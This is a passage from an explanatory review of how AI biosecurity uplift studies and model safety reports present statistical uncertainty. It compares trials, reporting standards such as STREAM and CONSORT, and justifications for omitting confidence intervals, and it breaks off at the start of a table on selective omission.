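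The estimate for a typical task depends on further assumptions. Hong and colleagues treated the five tasks as a sample from a wider population of similar tasks, though five is very few for estimating how much the effect varies between tasks. They assumed that each person has a level of skill that affects all of their results, so that one person's five results aren't counted as if they came from five people. The model also needs priors, which the paper describes as weakly informative. Hong and colleagues published their code, so a sceptic can rerun the model with different priors.

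They chose this model, which pools data across tasks, from four candidates by cross-validation, a check of how well a model predicts data left out when fitting it. It scored −309.0, and a version that estimated each task's effect separately scored −310.8, a gap too small to give much reason to prefer pooling. All four models gave broadly similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks. The analysis gives a useful estimate of what the data suggest about laboratory tasks in general, but it was not the planned test, and its upper limit is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

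Another exploratory analysis divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. That count can overstate the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few people who started well can put their arm ahead at every step. A separate model, which used the furthest step each person reached, gives a better measure of the strength of the evidence. It estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

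Hong and colleagues were unusually open about their changes of plan. They had intended to use a test based on the normal distribution, but switched to Fisher's exact test when successes turned out to be rare. They also lowered the pass mark for virus production. They made both changes before they learned who had been in which arm, so they could not have chosen either one to favour a particular result.

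The arms worked in separate spaces, so an equipment problem in one space could have affected only one arm, and the interval does not account for that. The paper also has a unit error in its results for intermediate milestones. It reports one difference as 10.85%, with limits of −0.04 and 0.25%, an interval that does not contain the estimate. The limits are proportions with a percent sign added, and should read about −4% and 25%.

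### Ten people and hundreds of answers

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger effect on biology problems that people solved at a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 participants, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long coding task each, with or without AI.

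The headline result from Zhang and colleagues is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) rather than success rates. They put accuracy at about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. If accuracy without AI is exactly 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to 18% with AI, which is 3.6 times as high. The interval for the ratio of success rates is then about 2.4 to 5.3.

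The published interval of 2.63 to 6.87 lies just above the laboratory trial's 0.24 to 2.62. After the conversion, when both intervals are ratios of success rates, they overlap slightly. A direct comparison of the two results still gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The larger statistical issue is that the study collected many answers from few people. In the written part, ten people gave roughly 390 answers to 206 questions, with two people answering most questions. When each person stays in one arm, the design effect sharply reduces how much information repeated answers add. Alternating each person between conditions avoids much of this loss, because someone who is good at biology puzzles raises the average in both conditions, and that advantage cancels out when the researchers subtract one average from the other.

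Differences in how much AI helps each person do not cancel out. Some of the ten participants may have been skilled at questioning a chatbot, while others may have copied its first answer. Asking more questions would measure the benefit to these ten people more precisely, but estimating how the benefit varies among novices in general would require more participants. A simple check is to subtract each person's accuracy without AI from their accuracy with it, then calculate a t interval from the ten differences. Differences in question difficulty would complicate this check, because each person saw different questions in the two conditions.

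Zhang and colleagues describe detailed models for measures of how people wrote, such as the length of an answer or how confident it sounded. Those models allow for differences between people, including differences in the effect of AI where possible. For the estimate of 4.16, they say only that they adjusted the accuracy figures for variability. If the adjustment allowed for people responding differently to AI, the interval applies to novices like these. If it treated the answers as independent, the interval is probably too narrow for that purpose. The effect is large enough that a wider interval might still exclude 1.

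Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of participants with AI tried to verify its answers and that 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. The study had 57 participants, but no whole number of people out of 57 or fewer gives 83.1%. Both figures fit a total of 77 (64/77 and 69/77), as do the other percentages for the AI condition. The researchers most likely counted each person once for every set of questions that person worked on, so an interval based on 77 independent people would be too narrow.

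Results for individual sets of questions are less certain than the overall figure. On a virology test with 60 questions, average scores were 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it. If each question had one attempt without AI, the score of 0.051 represents about three correct answers, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio considerably. About 15 people attempted each coding task, or seven or eight per condition. Everyone scored zero on one of these tasks, which, with eight people in a condition, is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%.

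People with AI did worse on only one set, a long virology exercise, where they scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.582 for people without AI. The difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI had less to add because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and with about 15 people, chance alone could also explain the difference.

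Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which they had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, so part of the novices' advantage may come from the extra time. An interval around the difference in scores would not account for this unequal time.

### The studies side by side

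The comparison covers the four studies whose results are detailed above. The newest models the researchers list as available to participants are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, so the intervals do not apply to models released in 2026.

| Study | Design and sample | Main outcome | Estimate | Uncertainty reported | Reason given for no interval | Researchers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
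| OpenAI, biologists | Randomised, 25 per arm | Accuracy of written plans, 1 to 10 | +0.88 points | Significance tests | None, but argues against relying on significance | At most mild uplift, not conclusive |
| OpenAI, students | Randomised, 25 per arm | Accuracy of written plans, 1 to 10 | +0.25 points | Significance tests | As above | As above |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Randomised, 5 per arm | Finishing a laboratory procedure at the first attempt | 60% with AI, 20% without | None, but every participant's results | None, but argues against formal hypothesis tests | Consistent with uplift; more participants needed |
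| Hong and colleagues | Randomised, 77 with AI and 76 without | Completing the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | 95% confidence interval for the difference, −9.9 to +6.9 points | Not applicable | No substantial increase in completion; modest benefit |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 people in both conditions, 47 mostly in one | Accuracy on biology problems at a computer | Odds ratio of 4.16 | 95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87 | Not applicable | Substantial uplift |

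## What reporting standards require

When OpenAI and the Los Alamos team published uplift results without intervals, AI evaluation had almost no agreed reporting rules. Several proposals have appeared since, and medicine has had a checklist for its trials since the 1990s. Most of these standards ask for a measure of uncertainty, but they differ on whether researchers may omit it. Few were designed for uplift studies with only ten participants.

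### STREAM's rule for benchmark scores

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Criterion 4(ii) covers uncertainty. To meet the minimum, a developer has to publish a confidence interval, a standard error or another suitable measure for each score, and state the confidence level of any interval. For full credit, the developer must also report how many times it ran the test and give the figures in the text, a table or a labelled graph.

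An assessor gives a report 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for partially satisfying it and 0 otherwise. A report must meet all of the minimum requirements to get 0.5. A chart that shows confidence intervals as error bars but doesn't state the confidence level therefore gets 0, the same as a chart with no error bars. Criterion 4(ii) has no exemption for small samples, and explaining why an interval is missing earns no points.

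This is a reasonable rule for benchmarks, because a developer can usually rerun the test at little cost. The number of runs matters too, because readers need it to check whether an interval is plausible. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples of good reporting, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Another example gives the same score and interval for five runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 8.2 points, as a third example suggests, a t interval would extend about 6 points in each direction with ten runs and about 10 with five.

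Several other criteria do accept an absence if the developer explains it.

| Criterion | What may be missing | What the developer provides instead |
|---|---|---|
| 2(iv-c) | A statistic for agreement between human graders | A statement that no statistic is suitable, for example because there are too few questions, and a description of the disagreements |
| 2(v-c) | A check of the automated grader | A brief explanation |
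| 3(ii) | Attempts to bypass the model's safeguards | A brief explanation, for example that the model refused none of the questions |
| 4(iii) | Tests under other conditions, such as with different safeguards | An explanation |
| 5(ii-a) | A comparison with human performance | Reasons why it was infeasible or would not be informative, with supporting details such as a cost estimate |

The detailed rubric in the appendix leaves out the exception for 4(iii), so an assessor who relies on the rubric may be stricter than one who follows the main text. A developer without a human comparison also has to provide another way to interpret the score, such as results from earlier models.

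Most of these exceptions excuse developers from extra work, such as recruiting experts or grading answers a second time. That excuse hardly applies to a confidence interval, which needs no new data. The exception for grader agreement is closer to the case of a small uplift study, because the data exist but may be too few for the usual statistic. Under that exception, the developer must acknowledge the gap and describe the disagreements in words. McCaslin and colleagues could have included the same condition in 4(ii) but did not.

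The standards are more lenient about uncertainty in human scores than in model scores. Under criterion 5(i-b), a report that gives the average score of a human comparison group without an interval can get half a point. But human scores are often less certain than model scores, because recruiting more experts is harder than rerunning a model. In another invented example, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. If that is a t interval, five experts with the same average and equally varied scores would have an interval of about 39% to 85%. A model that scored 47% would fall within that wider interval, but it would look clearly worse than the five experts if the report gave only the two averages.

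STREAM also requires the information to be in the model report itself. If a developer takes a human score from a benchmark's original paper but omits the interval, the report gets no credit for the interval in that paper. As an exception, developers may withhold sensitive details if they give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms the relevant point in the report.

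### Uplift studies in STREAM

None of these scores applies to uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues limited the first version to benchmarks and warned that studies of people would need additional criteria and changes to some of the existing ones. For example, the number of test runs has no direct equivalent in the study of ten people, where the nearest figure is the number of people or teams the researchers randomised.

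An appendix offers provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Researchers should explain how they chose the task and recruited participants, what they did to prevent cheating, and how much experience or training participants had with AI. If the sample is small, researchers should state what the study has the power to show and avoid overstating their conclusions.

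The advice on power is useful, but it doesn't replace a rule on intervals. Researchers reporting the ten-person study could follow that advice by stating that it had 14% power to detect a rise from 20% to 60%, and still leave out the interval of −16 to +73 percentage points. Readers would know that the study had low power, but not which effects its results ruled out.

In 2026, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* still described STREAM as excluding such trials. For now, McCaslin and colleagues refer researchers to guidance from other fields, including CONSORT, the main reporting standard for medical trials.

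### Medical trials and pilot studies

Many medical journals require authors to complete the CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) checklist when they submit a randomised trial. In the 2025 version, Hopewell and colleagues ask for the result in each arm and the estimated effect with its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval, for every primary and secondary outcome. If an outcome has only two values, such as pass or fail, authors should give both the absolute and relative effects.

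A report of the ten-person study that followed this CONSORT rule would state that 3 of 5 people passed with the chatbot and 1 of 5 without it. It would give the difference of 40 percentage points with its interval of −16 to +73, and the ratio of 3 with its interval of about 0.45 to 20. CONSORT makes no exception for small trials, where the interval changes the reader's conclusion most.

CONSORT requires an interval but doesn't prescribe how to calculate it. Newcombe's interval would meet the requirement, but so would the Wald interval for the same difference, −15 to +95 points, or a Wald interval of zero width for an arm in which nobody passed. Someone still has to check whether the method suits five people.

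The CONSORT extension to randomised pilot and feasibility trials (Eldridge et al., 2016) calls for a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval, with any estimate. It advises against testing hypotheses about whether a treatment works, because pilot trials are too small for such tests. Researchers who estimate the treatment's effect should therefore report an interval without a p-value.

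In their extension, Eldridge and colleagues recommend avoiding formal tests and giving an interval for the difference between the arms. OpenAI did roughly the opposite in its GPT-4 study, which relied on significance tests and gave average differences without intervals. Although that study was much larger than a typical pilot, it too could detect only very large effects. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos avoided formal tests but also gave no interval for the difference.

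The extension also shifts attention to the questions that a pilot can answer. Under it, researchers should explain how they chose the sample size and state any criteria they set in advance for deciding whether to go ahead with a larger trial. Suppose a pilot is meant to find out whether novices will stay to the end of a three-day procedure, and all ten do. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the completion rate is 69% to 100%. Researchers planning the larger trial should therefore allow for nearly a third of participants dropping out, even though no one did in the pilot.

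AI studies should keep CONSORT's item on precision, because the uncertainty in 3 passes out of 5 is the same whether the participants received a drug or a chatbot. But the 2026 guidelines note that CONSORT assumes treatments that stay the same during a trial, whereas a company can update its model halfway through. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension for medical AI, added 14 items on matters such as the algorithm's version, but it too assumes a clinical setting. These limitations are good reasons to add items for AI studies.

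### Machine learning's option to answer "no"

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, is more permissive. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to a checklist question about whether they report error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. They can answer "yes" if they provide error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims. They can also answer "no" if they justify it, and one example NeurIPS gives is that the error bars would have taken too much computing power.

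That example comes from a field in which calculating an error bar may require training a large model several times. In an uplift study, collecting the results is the expensive part, and calculating the interval takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. The checklist was designed for a problem that small uplift studies don't have, so its permission to answer "no" is a weak precedent for them.

Its instructions for authors who answer "yes" are more useful. These authors should state which sources of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated the bars, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. With those details, a reader would know what "50% ± 10%" means. The instructions also warn against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. For example, the Wald interval puts the upper limit for 3 passes out of 5 at 103%.

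The NeurIPS checklist accepts a significance test in place of a confidence interval, but CONSORT does not. The ten-person study could therefore satisfy the checklist by reporting only p = 0.52, and a reader would learn very little about how large the uplift might be.

### Newer guidance on AI evaluation

The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* are the closest match to uplift studies, because they cover randomised trials of access to AI in any field. They prioritise estimates of effect size, with confidence intervals, over a verdict of significant or not significant, although they also set a strict 0.5% significance level for novel claims. They require sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation with other reasonable methods or assumptions. For the ten-person study, researchers could report Agresti and Caffo's interval of −21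 to +78 points next to Newcombe's to show that the conclusion does not depend on the method.

The guidelines support this with evidence from the social and behavioural sciences, where only about a third of reanalyses closely matched the original results. Different analysts can get different answers from the same data, and an interval from a single analysis does not reflect this variation. However, the guidelines are a proposal presented at a workshop in 2026, and developers have no obligation to follow them.

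*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, comes closest to asking directly about omissions. It asks evaluators which sources of uncertainty they considered, which they excluded and what trade-offs led to those choices. It also asks which measures of uncertainty they used and what those measures assume. The researchers in the ten-person study might answer that their interval covers chance in who took part and who joined which arm, but not the choice of task, because they tested only one. Researchers who have no interval could also answer the question about excluded sources.

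The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of a model against Meta's risk framework, gives bootstrap confidence intervals for its biology benchmarks. It says the intervals combine uncertainty from the limited number of questions in each test with uncertainty from variation in the model's answers between runs. Readers can't separate the two, but they know the intervals include both.

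Official guidance has concentrated on tests that need no human participants. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its *Best Practice* document in July 2026. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore. The document covers evaluations in which software grades a model's answers. It advises evaluators to choose enough questions and repeat runs for adequate statistical power within their budget, and to make sure any human scores used for comparison are statistically robust. It excludes uplift studies and the interpretation of results, and refers anyone designing an uplift study to preliminary suggestions that RAND published in 2025.

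The same document summarises part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to the network, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Under the 33 guidelines, internal validity means that AI access caused the difference, and external validity means that the result holds for other people and settings, so neither covers statistical precision. A well-run trial with five people per arm could have high internal validity and still have an interval 89 points wide. Regulators could read the three terms broadly enough to include precision, but the terms alone don't require a developer to publish an interval.

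The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, asks in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) that studies report participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI system under test. Readers need those details to judge whom an interval applies to.

### What model reports disclosed in 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed. For most benchmarks, two analysts scored every applicable criterion separately, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Only one analyst initially assessed the Gemini report. Reed and colleagues sent their judgements to the companies for comment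 before finalising them.

All three developers had used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve problems in laboratory work. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for its results on this test, but it was also the only one to leave out the human experts' scores. So none of the reports showed both how the model compared with experts and how certain its score was.

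Overall, 8 of 23 criteria were fully satisfied by at least one report for at least one benchmark, and another 8 were partly satisfied. No report met the remaining 7. Results for individual benchmarks were worse than these combined figures.

| Model report | Criteria at least partly satisfied for one benchmark |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on a test of laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 on long-form biorisk questions |
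| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 |

These totals measure how much a developer disclosed, so a low total doesn't mean the evaluation was poor. They also don't measure uncertainty reporting in particular, since the report with the lowest totals was the one that gave intervals for the virology test.

An interval would not have solved every problem that Reed and colleagues found. OpenAI's report gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, the same score of 59% on a version of the virology test in which each question had one correct choice. When the test's designers later used a harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have reached its ceiling, and a narrow interval around 59% would only have strengthened the impression that the two models were equally capable.

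Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites other analyses that found a decline. It adds that developers' reports often mention outside evaluators without explaining what those evaluators did. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI describes the methods and results of most biological evaluations as often very opaque, and doubts that concern about dangerous information fully explains this.

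Reed and colleagues' audit left out uplift studies because STREAM does not cover them. It therefore scored how Anthropic reported its benchmarks for Claude Opus 4, but not how it reported a small controlled trial of whether AI helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, although that trial helped decide the model's safeguards. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people per group.

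### The gap for small uplift studies

| Standard | What it covers | What it asks for | Whether uncertainty may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmarks | An interval or another measure of uncertainty | No credit for an explanation; sensitive details may go to an independent party |
| CONSORT 2025 | Randomised trials, mainly medical | The effect and its precision for each outcome | No exception for small trials |
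| CONSORT pilot extension | Randomised pilot and feasibility trials | Uncertainty for any estimate, and no tests of effectiveness | No exception for small trials |
| NeurIPS checklist | Machine-learning papers | Error bars, intervals or significance tests for the main claims | Yes, with a justification |
| *Evaluation Cards* | AI evaluations | The measures used, their assumptions and the sources of uncertainty | Asks which sources evaluators excluded and why |

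Under all of the standards, an estimate should come with some measure of its uncertainty. CONSORT and the NeurIPS checklist were both written for fields in which small samples are common, and neither treats a small sample alone as a reason to omit that measure. Explaining why the measure is missing can satisfy the NeurIPS checklist but gets no credit under STREAM's criterion 4(ii).

A strict rule works well when the data support an interval, even a very wide one. It works badly for designs such as one team per arm with a score as the outcome, because any interval then depends on an assumed spread between teams. A developer who wanted full marks could assume a small spread and publish a narrow interval, while one who admitted that the data could not support an interval would get no credit. Under a permissive rule, however, a developer with five people per arm could write "sample too small"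 and omit an interval that takes minutes to calculate.

STREAM's exception for grader agreement suggests a way to avoid both problems. Researchers would have to report an interval whenever their design allowed one. Otherwise, they would have to explain why it didn't and publish something else instead, such as every participant's or team's score. An assessor could check that explanation against the design, because whether a method can produce an interval depends on the number of people or teams and the type of outcome.

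NTI, a security organisation with a working group on biological evaluations, points out that good reporting can show whether evaluators tested different systems or used different procedures, but cannot establish that two methods measure the same thing (NTI, 2026).

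## Good and bad reasons for leaving an interval out

Some standards, such as the NeurIPS checklist, let researchers explain why they left out an interval. Someone then has to judge the explanation, and it helps to ask whether the reason would still hold if the result had come out the other way, whether a reader can check it, and whether the researchers have weakened their conclusion to reflect the missing interval.

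Researchers usually know their results by the time they decide what to publish, so if their reason for leaving out an interval applies only to unwelcome results, they can choose what readers see. If nobody can check the reason, readers have to trust a developer with money at stake. Without an interval, readers can't tell how far the estimate might be from the truth, so a confident conclusion has little support.

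A developer that never calculated intervals, said so, and claimed nothing beyond the raw counts could give acceptable answers to all three questions. It would mislead nobody, but it would still be unhelpful because readers would have to calculate the intervals themselves.

| Reason | Holds whatever the result? | Can a reader check it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interval exists for the design | Yes | Yes, from the sample size and type of outcome | Sound if the researchers only describe the results |
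| The only available interval assumes something false | Yes | Yes, if the report gives the evidence | Sound if the researchers only describe the results |
| The outcome is a narrative | Yes | Yes | Sound if the researchers make no claim about amounts |
| The report gives every participant's result | Yes | Yes | Sound if the researchers make no general claim |
| The interval is too wide | No | Yes | Fails |
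| The result was not significant | No | Yes | Fails |
| Readers would be confused | Yes | Hardly | Fails |
| The study was only a pilot | Not if the researchers chose the label afterwards | Only with a dated plan | Fails if the result supports a release decision |
| There was no time | Yes | Yes, by doing the calculation | Fails |
| Information hazard | Only under a rule set in advance | Only through an independent party | Rarely sound for the interval alone |
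| Cost | Yes | Yes | Explains a small sample but seldom a missing interval |

### Reasons that can hold

One clearly good reason for leaving an interval out is that the design can't produce a usable one, as when each arm has one team and the outcome is a score. The researchers chose how many teams to use before they had any results, and a reader can count the teams. The researchers can report both scores and say that the study can't explain the difference.

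Researchers can also reasonably withhold an interval if they know that one of its assumptions is false. Suppose five people with a chatbot agree to work alone, but observers see them copying from one set of notes. All five pass, compared with one of five controls. Newcombe's method gives an interval of +19 to +96 percentage points, but it assumes the five results are independent. If the copying was so thorough that the five results count as only one, the interval is −10 to +96. The researchers should leave out the first interval but could publish the second as a worst case.

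A false assumption behind an interval can be a good reason to leave it out, but this reason applies less often than it might seem. An assumption that nobody has checked may still be true, and another method may avoid the problem. For example, a t interval is misleading if most people score 0 and a few score 100, but the researchers can still calculate an interval for the share of people who scored above 50.

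Narrative findings, such as an account of where volunteers got stuck, don't need an interval. But if the researchers write that the chatbot "usually" cleared up the confusion, that is a claim about a proportion, and readers can fairly ask for the count and an interval.

Some scientists publish results for individuals without estimating anything about a wider population. *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, an article about research on animal minds, describes small-N research, in which scientists run many trials on each of a few individuals and treat each individual as a separate experiment. Hermann Ebbinghaus did this kind of research when he tested his own memory and drew the forgetting curve from the results. Researchers could study uplift this way if each person did many tasks both with and without AI, as ten novices did for Zhang and colleagues.

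The ten-person study doesn't fit that approach because each person was in only one arm, so nobody's individual uplift is known. The researchers could publish all ten results and claim only that three of the five people with the chatbot passed, as did one of the five without it. That would be honest, and readers could calculate the interval themselves. Claiming that the chatbot helped would go beyond those results. A developer deciding whether to release a model can rarely justify leaving out the interval this way, because the decision concerns people who weren't in the study.

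### Reasons that fail

Width is a weak reason for leaving out an interval of −16 to +73 points. If every chatbot user and no control had passed, the researchers would surely have printed the interval of +39 to +100, which is also wide. A lack of significance is an even weaker reason, because by definition it excludes intervals only for results that are not significant.

There is some evidence that intervals confuse readers. Cumming, Fidler and Vaux (2007), in *Error bars in experimental biology*, wrote that experimental biologists are often unsure how to use and interpret error bars. *Error bars*, a later column for biologists, demonstrates one cause. An error bar, like the figure after a "±", can represent different measures. Depending on the measure, two bars can overlap when the difference is significant, or leave a gap when it is not. The column's first remedy is to state which measure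 the bar represents.

Leaving out the interval can cause worse confusion. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on 100 questions. The 95% interval for the first is 74% to 89%, which includes the second model's score, so the difference may be chance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collected uplift estimates for successive AI models. The estimates seemed to approach twofold and then fell with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The paper warned that both the rise and the fall might be noise, because the estimates came from small samples and had no confidence intervals. In a pass-or-fail trial with ten people per arm, one person's result can cause a change of that kind. Four passes against two is a twofold uplift, while three against two is 1.5-fold.

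Calling a study a pilot justifies not testing whether AI helps. It no longer justifies omitting the interval once a developer uses the result to support a release decision, because the developer is then treating the pilot as a full trial. If the researchers planned the study as their main evidence and renamed it a pilot after seeing the result, only a dated plan would reveal the change.

Readers can easily check a claim that there was too little time by doing the calculation and seeing how long it takes. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state how long they had to interpret their results before deployment. A team with two days had time to calculate Newcombe's interval, though perhaps not to fit a statistical model that pools several tasks. It could publish the simple interval first and the fuller analysis later.

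### Plotting the points instead

Some scientists recommend, in good faith, leaving out error bars for very small samples. Cumming and colleagues advise biologists with only three results to plot the three points and omit error bars and statistics. *A guide to open science practices for animal research* also warns that error bars might not be meaningful if a sample is too small.

In one example from Cumming and colleagues, the three results are 28.7, 38.7 and 52.6. The mean is 40, and the t interval runs from about 10 to 70. Results of 33, 33 and 54 have the same mean and almost the same interval, although two are identical and the third is much higher. A reader who saw only the mean and interval could not tell these data sets apart.

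*Beyond Bar and Line Graphs* (Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 703 articles from leading physiology journals, most of which showed continuous data as bar or line graphs. It pointed out that many different distributions can produce the same graph, and that the full data may suggest a different conclusion. *Why showing raw data matters* (Scientifically Sound, 2016), which summarises this argument, says that error bars on small data sets hide outliers and make readers assume a normal distribution. Three data points are too few to test that assumption, so a precise-looking interval may lead readers to trust a model that can't be checked.

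The objection to leaving the interval out is that readers will imagine one that is too narrow. An obvious guess is the range of the points, 29 to 53, which is less than half as wide as the t interval and has only 75% coverage as an interval for the median. Comparing two arms by eye is even harder. With three people per arm, chance alone will make everyone in one arm score higher than everyone in the other in one study out of ten, and a plot showing all three people with a chatbot above all three without it would look convincing.

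The two sides disagree about whether to add an interval that depends on an untestable assumption. Both want every point on the plot, and neither would accept an average by itself or an unlabeled error bar. Neither thinks three people can support a strong conclusion. In an uplift study with scores, researchers can address most of both sides' concerns by publishing the points and the interval together and stating the assumption. If they have room for only one, the points are the better choice, because readers can calculate the interval from the points but not the points from the interval.

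Biologists can also do without error bars more easily than uplift researchers can. *Replicates and repeats* (Vaux, Fidler and Cumming, 2012) explains that evidence of reproducibility can come from repeating the whole experiment several times or from formal inference, usually confidence intervals or significance tests. A cell biologist may be able to repeat an experiment the following week, but researchers typically run an uplift study once, so if they also omit the interval, they have neither kind of evidence.

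The advice to plot points also helps little with pass/fail results. A plot of 3 passes out of 5 shows nothing beyond the count, and the Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't assume a normal distribution. A developer with such results therefore can't cite the advice as a reason to omit the interval.

### Information hazard

An information hazard is the risk that publishing true information will help someone cause harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons by studying AI assistance in weapons development or publishing the results. They often test people on harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify some of the relevant data, particularly data on how states use AI.

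These are good reasons for withholding the details of a task, but they rarely justify publishing an estimate without its interval, because the interval adds so little information. If a developer reports that 3 of 5 people passed with the chatbot and 1 of 5 passed without it, anyone can calculate the interval of −16 to +73 percentage points. If the developer reports only the success rates, 60% and 20%, the interval also reveals the sample size, because ten people per arm would have given −2 to +67. It is hard to see how an attacker could use the sample size.

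McCaslin and colleagues give as examples of hazardous information details of how to acquire weapons or carry out critical parts of an attack, and little-known details about specific pathogens. ISED advises evaluators to consider withholding datasets with safety-critical content, findings from adversarial testing that could help attackers, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. Neither list includes measures of uncertainty, and ISED proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

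An interval could help an attacker if a study reported results for separate steps of a dangerous process. Suppose the estimated uplift is 30 points for each of two steps, but the intervals are +10 to +50 for the first and −20 to +65 for the second. An attacker could see from the intervals that the AI's help is more dependable on the first step. But the list of steps is more dangerous than the intervals, and the estimates already draw attention to it. The developer could withhold the whole breakdown and still publish the estimate and interval for the overall task.

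A high upper limit might also attract attackers. McCaslin and colleagues mention such "attention hazards" alongside information hazards. A report of no observed uplift may discourage someone from trying a model, whereas an interval of −45 to +45 points leaves open the possibility that the model would help a great deal. However, omitting the interval would also falsely reassure regulators, who read the same report, and attackers can try the model themselves once it is on sale.

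Information hazard is an unusual reason for leaving out an interval because it can legitimately depend on the result. Evidence of a large uplift is more dangerous to publish than evidence of no uplift. But if a developer withheld intervals only for alarming results, readers would soon learn to treat a missing interval as a sign of large uplift, which would defeat the purpose. It would be safer to send every interval to a government institute, which would also prevent the developer from choosing which intervals the public sees.

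STREAM already lets such an institute's confirmation stand in for publication, but for an interval the confirmation has to be specific. Readers learn much more from confirmation that the one-sided 95% upper limit on uplift was below a threshold the developer had set in advance, even without numbers, than from a statement that the institute reviewed the study. The reviewers need every participant's result, so that they can repeat the calculation, and proof of when the developer chose the threshold. To provide that proof, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes hold study plans in access-controlled repositories and arrange an independent review of the methods before data collection begins.

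Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw documentation as a question of how much detail to give each audience. One suggested advisory boards of domain and scientific experts to assess information hazards independently. ISED similarly distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers.

Confidential review prevents other researchers from combining the interval with their own results. Reed and colleagues argue that the field would benefit from sharing evaluation details with a wider pool of reviewers. A specific statement from an independent institute can replace a published interval in a release decision, but it is much less useful to scientists trying to work out how much AI helps in general.

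### Cost

Cost often explains why a study has so few participants. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Another pointed out that testing a different model would require new participants. These costs limit the sample, but researchers calculate an interval from data they already have, so leaving it out saves almost nothing.

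Statistical analysis doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Paskov and colleagues grouped the difficulties practitioners reported by the kind of validity each one threatened. They left out statistical conclusion validity because the practitioners' concerns weren't about statistical estimation. Several interviewees said that uplift studies produce unusually rich records of how participants use AI, which researchers can analyse after the study.

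Some analyses are expensive. A mixed model covering several tasks may take a statistician days, and a second round of expert grading could take weeks, but a basic interval requires neither. If a study recorded only the average score in each arm, though, the researchers can't calculate an interval without running the study again. The cost of doing so is a good reason to leave the interval out, as long as they admit that they didn't keep the individual scores and claim nothing beyond the averages.

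The cell-biology paper *Replication stress induces POLQ-mediated structural variant formation throughout common fragile sites* is a good model for citing limited time and money. The researchers explain that these limits kept them from repeating all the controls in every batch of experiments. They plot all the relevant data points and colour them by batch. They also warn that experiments performed only once should be interpreted cautiously, and they don't base their conclusions mainly on them. Uplift researchers could likewise treat a ten-person result as a supplement to other evidence.

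A developer who blames cost for a weak study but still bases a release decision on it is drawing a stronger conclusion than the study supports. ISED suggests that expectations about disclosure should rise with a system's potential impact and risk, so cost is a weaker excuse for a study of biological weapons than for one of office work.

### Selective omission

Even an acceptable reason becomes misleading if researchers apply it to only some results. Suppose they test ten people with a chatbot and ten without it on four harmless tasks.

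| Task | Passed with chatbot | Passed without | Difference | Newcombe's 95% interval | In the report? |
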